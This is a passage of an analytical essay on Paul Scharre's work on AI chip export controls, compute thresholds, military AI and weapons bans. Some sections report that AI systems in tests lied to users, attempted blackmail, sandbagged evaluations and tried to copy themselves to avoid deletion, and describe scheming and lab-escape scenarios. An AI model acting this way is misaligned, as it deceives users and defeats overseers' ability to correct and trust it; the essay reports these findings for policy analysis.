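Scharre had described his calculation as an upper limit on costs, and its main condition was never met. Nvidia responded to the first controls with the A800 and H800, which were just within the rules, and Chinese firms bought about 100,000 of them before the United States banned those too in October 2023. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Scharre also knew of smuggling and cloud rentals, and a CNAS commentary in Foreign Policy (2023) had already called the controls "too leaky" to rely on. Officials had said that the limit on chip performance would not change, but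 the government then loosened the controls. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a better chip than the banned H100, to approved customers in China.

Scharre's formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The table shows how the delay in matching a 2026 frontier model depends on the newest chips a developer can get. The last column uses the top of the range for algorithmic progress in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

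| Newest chips available | Cost compared with 2026 chips | Delay at Scharre's rate (2.7-fold a year) | Delay at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (Scharre's assumption) | 7.2 times | 24 months | 13 months |
| 2022 | 3.7 times | 16 months | 9 months |
| 2024 | 1.9 times | 8 months | 4 months |

Leaky and loosened controls could therefore account for most of the difference if Chinese developers had enough chips from 2024. That is a big assumption, and the formula does not account for the number of chips. A lag of only three or four months would also require algorithms to be improving faster than Scharre assumed, or Chinese developers to have some other advantage.

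Scharre told DW that China's gap was likely to widen as chips improved, but on general benchmarks it is now small. Downloading American open-weight models doesn't explain this, since Raschka put the best of those, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, further back than Kimi. Chinese companies may have trained on the answers of closed American models, as OpenAI alleged of DeepSeek in 2025, which chip controls would not prevent.

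### The 10^26 threshold

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has legal duties. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 set one at 10^26 operations. Companies that used more than this to train a model had to tell the government about the model, its possible hazards and their safety tests. Officials chose the number because it was higher than any publicly known model had used, about five times GPT-4's total. Scharre pointed out that it was not based on any known danger.

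As chips and algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a lower training cost and a more capable model. Scharre estimated that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $155 million in 2024 and, with better chips, $30 million in 2029. He estimated that with better algorithms as well, matching the performance of a 2024 model trained with that much compute would cost about $10 million by 2026 and less than $1 million by 2028.

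That projection is hard to check exactly because no known model passed 10^26 FLOP until 2025, but DeepSeek's V3 suggests it was plausible. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million and reported results comparable to leading closed models of 2024, though those models had used less than 10^26 FLOP.

Scharre set out what regulators could do about this:

- They could lower the threshold if models at this level proved dangerous. To keep covering everything as capable as a 2024 model of 10^26 FLOP, they would have to cut it about 50-fold by 2028.
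- They could raise it as training runs grew, so that it covered only the most advanced models of the day.
- They could hold it at 10^26 to slow the spread of later capabilities. If frontier models reach 10^28 FLOP in 2028, developers would need about five more years of algorithmic progress to match them with runs below the threshold.

Scharre did not choose among these options, because the choice depends on how dangerous the models turn out to be. Lowering the threshold tracks the danger most closely but soon becomes hard to enforce, since by 2028 it would apply to runs costing less than $1 million. Raising it keeps the number of regulated companies small, but it removes each generation of models from oversight just as more people become able to build them. Holding it steady is a compromise that would affect few developers, because Scharre expected a run of 10^26 FLOP to cost tens of millions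 of dollars throughout the 2020s.

### Is compute a good measure of risk?

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for fixed thresholds to work. A small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a large general one.

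Scharre had already conceded part of this. He wrote that compute is an input, and that a model's capabilities are what can cause harm. But a regulator can know the size of a training run before it starts, when the model's capabilities are still unknown. He therefore wanted the threshold to trigger closer scrutiny, not to decide whether a model was safe. Lennart Heim, who had commented on drafts of Scharre's report, and Leonie Koessler made a similar case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They recommended compute as a first filter, with other evidence used to determine what a developer must do next. This is a good answer for large general-purpose models, but a compute filter still misses small specialized ones.

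The newer training methods are a more serious problem. A ranking by training compute would probably put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, a weaker model. Regulators can partly correct for this by counting the compute used for reinforcement learning after pre-training. But that count would still miss what a model gains from working longer on each problem, because that happens after training. As these gains have grown, training compute has become a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it was in 2024.

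### What became of the threshold

The federal reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department had not yet finished a rule requiring regular reports.

California kept the number in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also requires a state agency to review the definitions every year, so California could adopt any of Scharre's options. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also uses 10^26.

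Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate smaller models on other grounds or change the threshold as algorithms improve. At Scharre's rates, a training run at the European threshold would cost about $8 million in 2026, and one at the American threshold about $80 million. The European rules therefore reach many more developers, but they also make a dangerous model less likely to escape notice.

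### His testimony to Congress

Scharre's message to Congress was quite different. On March 12, 2024, a day before CNAS published his report, he appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee. In his written statement, *Preserving U.S. Military Advantage Amid Rapid Technological Change* (2024), he wrote, as in the report's introduction, that the computing behind leading AI systems had grown ten billionfold since 2010 and was doubling every six months. He observed that missiles had not become ten billion times faster over the same period.

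The report treats this growth as a reason to prepare regulation, but he told the senators it was a reason for the military to adopt commercial technology faster. The Defense Department's share of the world's research and development spending had fallen from 36 percent in 1960 to 3 percent, so it had to buy much of what it once would have invented. The report also presents the spread of AI as a danger that rules might slow. In his statement, he treated the spread as giving rivals the same opportunities, so that the only question was whether the United States "also competes or falls behind." He asked Congress to help the Pentagon move fast and take risks, and did not ask for rules on frontier models.

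Answering senators' early questions in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Global Security Challenges and U.S. Strategy* (2024), Scharre called the Pentagon's list of 14 critical technologies "a shopping list" and said the Pentagon should set priorities partly by how fast each technology was improving. He also said that nobody in the government was looking at the technology competition with China as a whole.

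He had made a similar argument in the House on October 19, 2023, eleven days before Biden's order, when discussing Replicator, a Pentagon plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. In *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (2023), Scharre called the plan necessary for deterring China and said the Pentagon should have started a decade earlier. Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month and could replace them because they were cheap. Major American weapons programs, by contrast, took an average of 11 years to produce something usable.

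Frontier models did not come up in his testimony that day. When a congressman asked about technology companies that refuse military work on ethical grounds, Scharre said this had been "more noise than substance", according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Can It Work?* (2024). He also complained that "export control barriers are killing us", meaning the arms-trade rules that make it hard to share drones with Australia, not the controls on AI chips.

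The hearings' subjects may explain the contrast. The House had called him to discuss a drone program. The Senate committee was preparing the annual defense bill, and other committees handle most regulation of commercial technology. Wanting the Pentagon to buy drones faster is also consistent with wanting AI companies to report their largest training runs.

Neither written statement mentions safety testing, and the subjects explain this omission less well. Safety testing had long been one of his main worries about military AI, and the Armed Services committees oversee the department that would do it. He did tell the House that soldiers and developers should try out new drones together and keep improving them. This would catch some faults, but he recommended it mainly as a way to learn how to use the drones effectively.

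## How did defense and AI-safety audiences respond, and did he leave weapons behind?

Few people have published arguments about Scharre's work on frontier models. Hooker, for example, criticized compute thresholds in general. The best sign that specialists took the work seriously is that Lennart Heim, who made a similar case for thresholds, commented on drafts of the 2024 report. Most of the other evidence is interviews, grants and a place on TIME's 2023 list of influential people in AI. People evidently wanted to hear from Scharre or fund CNAS's work, but they didn't necessarily agree with his forecasts or licensing plan.

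### What each audience asked him about

AI-safety audiences have mostly asked Scharre about war. Rodriguez recorded her interview with him for 80,000 Hours on October 23 and 24, 2025, and it came out on December 17, according to CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025). The interview runs more than two hours and forty minutes, and about nine of those minutes are on AGI. Most of the rest covers drone swarms, nuclear command, cyberwar and China. Rodriguez didn't ask about his compute projections or licensing AI companies. The hosts of a podcast by the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit concerned with technology's effects on society, likewise asked him whether the trend toward autonomous warfare was inevitable.

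Funders concerned with catastrophic risk have supported CNAS's work on both military AI and advanced AI. Open Philanthropy granted $101,187 over 18 months for the working group on military AI. Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* describes a $156,770 grant to improve how the U.S. government detects and responds to threats from advanced AI.

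Defense audiences have also asked Scharre about war and China. *Paul Scharre explains the global AI arms race* (2025), the 200th episode of the podcast from the defense news site Defense One, covers drones, the technology race with China and the war in Ukraine. Scharre rejects the title's phrase "arms race" as a description of military AI.

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that AGI and superintelligence still sounded like science fiction to most people in national security. This puzzled him, because the same people spend their careers on hypothetical wars. They would take seriously a detailed scenario of a years-long war with China, even one with limited nuclear use. But if he described an AI agent escaping from a lab and taking down the power grid, they would tell him he had watched too many movies. He had heard the same about drone swarms 15 years earlier, and expected opinion to shift again.

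Some defense writers have gone further than he has. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade, followed by an "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought and war.

### Criticism of the funding

The most pointed public criticism concerns who pays for AI policy work in Washington. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) reported for Semafor on groups with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and counts AI catastrophe among its main concerns. Open Philanthropy had by then spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. Matsakis named CNAS as one of its grantees and, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that CNAS was coordinating with a newer group,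 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Neither organization answered her requests for comment. She thought lawmakers also needed to hear from people outside this circle.

Her article came out on October 20, 2023, the day after Scharre, CNAS's best-known AI expert, testified in the House about cheap drones. Describing CNAS as part of a campaign about AI doom would have left out much of his work that week.

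David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made a much broader attack in November 2025. He blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex", Roytburg (2025) reported in the Fortune article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organizations and traced much of their money to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. Sacks also cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Roytburg mentions neither CNAS nor Scharre.

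Open Philanthropy replied that AI could bring enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work on both. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, answered that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the billionaires' concerns. He added that a risk doesn't become less serious because some rich people believe in it. The polling gap also gives Sacks's case little support, since the two countries differ in many ways besides the grants their think tanks receive.

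The funding may have affected Scharre's choice of subject more than his opinions. He was writing about brittle machines and accidents before Open Philanthropy first paid for his work, but compute governance became a line of work at CNAS with the 2022 project. The timing doesn't show whether the funder steered CNAS toward the subject or CNAS sought money for work it already wanted to do.

### His views on general AI

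Scharre's expectations have changed a good deal since 2017, when he thought general-purpose learning was unlikely in the near future. He told 80,000 Hours it was "kind of bonkers" to doubt that AGI could transform society within a few decades. He said things he might once have expected by 2040 were already happening. He also noted that even critics of the AI companies now put AGI about a decade away, which he didn't think was long.

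Scharre said autonomous weapons were "not really the scary stuff". He worried more about people using AI to design biological weapons or to attack power grids and water plants, because such tools could let many more people commit violence on an extreme scale. He thought the worst outcomes were improbable but did not want to find out. This fear fits his calculations of how quickly frontier capabilities become cheap. In 2023 he had told TIME that some future systems might be too dangerous to build.

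Scharre's argument about loss of control started from existing malware, such as worms that copy themselves across networks and botnets that take over other people's computers. Language models had occasionally tried in tests to copy themselves or protect their goals. As of October 2025, he thought the main thing holding them back was their limited skill at software engineering, which he was sure would improve. The result could be malware that adapts as defenders fight it, much as new variants kept appearing during the COVID pandemic. Defenders would have AI too, but they might hesitate to run an unpredictable system on their own networks, while attackers could accept the risk.

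He was more skeptical about AI seizing political power. He wanted to know how a coup by an AI, or by a few people using one, would work, and thought it would probably require armies far more automated than today's. He found it easier to imagine AI gaining influence without military force, through corporations and the information people see. He complained that many writers treat AGI as the point where "magic happens" and physical limits stop mattering, and suspected this was one reason defense experts dismissed the subject.

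### Do decades of military change fit his compute projections?

Scharre expects war to change much more slowly than AI. Some Chinese scholars write of a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control. Scharre gave 80,000 Hours a rough timetable, counting from late 2025:

| Years ahead | What he expects |
|---|---|
| 5–10 | More drones with somewhat more autonomy; isolated use of autonomous weapons |
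| 15–20 | Small swarms for scouting or for striking targets that people have approved; wider use of autonomous weapons |
| 30–40 | Something close to the battlefield singularity |

He made an exception for cyberspace, where he expected people to give up control much sooner.

In 2024, Scharre projected that effective compute would reach about 3 million times GPT-4's in 2030 even if spending slowed. The two forecasts are about different things, and he attributes the gap between them to adoption. He estimated that the U.S. military was, charitably, five years behind the frontier of AI, and perhaps ten. Militaries have to imagine a new way of fighting, buy the equipment through a slow bureaucracy, learn how to use it and give up old identities. Air Force drone crews wear flight suits on the ground and call themselves pilots. The Army thinks of its crews as operators, and it was quicker to automate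 takeoff and landing on basically the same aircraft.

A ten-year lag isn't enough to explain Scharre's forecast of 2055 or later. A military that far behind would be using the AI of 2030 in 2040, but he expects only small swarms in the early 2040s. His forecasts are consistent if an army that has the technology needs another generation to reorganize around it. He believes roughly this, and it has historical precedent. But it assumes that AI does little to speed up the reorganization, or the design and production of the drones.

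There are other reasons to think the timetable is too slow. Scharre says AI progress keeps surprising him. He also argues that militaries learn what works by fighting, and the war in Ukraine has already put tens of thousands of drones on the front lines, though people still steer most of them. By March 2026, a little over four months after the interview, the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic over access to its Claude model without guardrails. Having access to a model doesn't mean using it well, but a military that demands a leading company's current model is not five years behind in every respect.

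### Rules for military AI

Scharre wrote about that dispute in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned about mass surveillance at home and about weapons that choose whom to kill. The Pentagon believed it needed the most capable AI, without limits on those uses, to stay ahead of its competitors. Scharre wanted the military to adopt AI faster but keep it under human control. He blamed the delays on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a military culture that resists change, not on ethical concerns.

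The commentary combines his two subjects. In tests, AI systems have lied to users, tried to blackmail them, deliberately done badly on evaluations and attempted to copy themselves to avoid deletion. AI-safety researchers use the term "scheming" for a system secretly working against its users or developers. Scharre described scheming to a defense audience as a new kind of insider threat, which militaries would need new ways to test for and monitor.

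He also gave a practical reason for testing. After Patriot batteries shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. Soldiers stop using a weapon they don't trust, so a faulty one is of little use even to a commander who cares only about winning. His statements to Congress in 2023 and 2024 did not include this argument for safety testing.

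He has also continued his other work on war. In CNAS's *Iran, Ukraine, and the Future of War* (2026), a September interview, the journalist Robert Wright asked him how new technology was changing both conflicts and whether American military technology was falling behind.

### Which bans he thinks are possible

Scharre does not support a total ban on autonomous weapons. He told 80,000 Hours that he understood the sentiment but that a ban was unrealistic because no major military power backed one. Some of its advocates come from the movement that won bans on landmines and cluster munitions after the Cold War. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since changed the politics, and he thought anyone proposing to deny Ukrainians a useful weapon would need a very strong case. He did not want a free-for-all either. In an earlier interview with Harvard International Review, *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building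 Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, he said the main question was what the United States, Russia and China could agree on.

One possibility is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as opposed to tanks, ships or radars. Militaries would give up less by accepting it. A swarm attacking air defenses may be unable to get human approval if the enemy jams its communications, but human targets move slowly enough that an operator can usually stay involved. The moral case is also stronger. A soldier can climb out of a tank and run away, but "you can't stop being a person." Scharre feared that an army might send such weapons after everyone an algorithm had labeled an enemy based on phone contacts or social media. He admitted that the heavy jamming in Ukraine gives armies a reason to want these weapons.

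Scharre thought agreement on nuclear weapons should be easier. The United States has a policy of keeping humans in control of decisions to use them, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle, and Britain and France have made similar statements. He wanted Russia to join them. He would still allow AI to help, for instance by looking for reasons a missile warning might be false, as Petrov did.

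For peacetime encounters, he suggested an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other, modeled on the U.S.-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. He also wanted autonomous systems to have built-in limits on how much damage they could do if something went wrong before a person had to approve further action.

Some of the dangers Scharre himself describes support the case for a broader treaty. A weapon that attacks only vehicles can still kill civilians if it hits a tank parked beside a hospital. Two fleets of drones that attack only ships and radars could still start a flash war. And people may feel less responsible for killing when software chooses the target, whether that target is a soldier or the truck the soldier is driving. A ban on anti-personnel weapons would solve none of these problems. His peacetime agreement would help limit escalation before a war,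 but he doesn't expect it to hold once a war begins.

Enforcement is difficult for narrow bans too. Inspectors can't check what a drone's software will attack as easily as they can count missile silos, and no country will open its nuclear command systems to a rival. Scharre argues that a country doesn't need to verify that others comply if it would follow the rule anyway. The United States gave up biological weapons, even though others may have secret programs, because it considers them too dangerous to use. That reasoning works well for nuclear launch decisions, which no sensible government wants to hand to a machine, but less well for anti-personnel drones, because an army facing heavy jamming would have a good reason to cheat.
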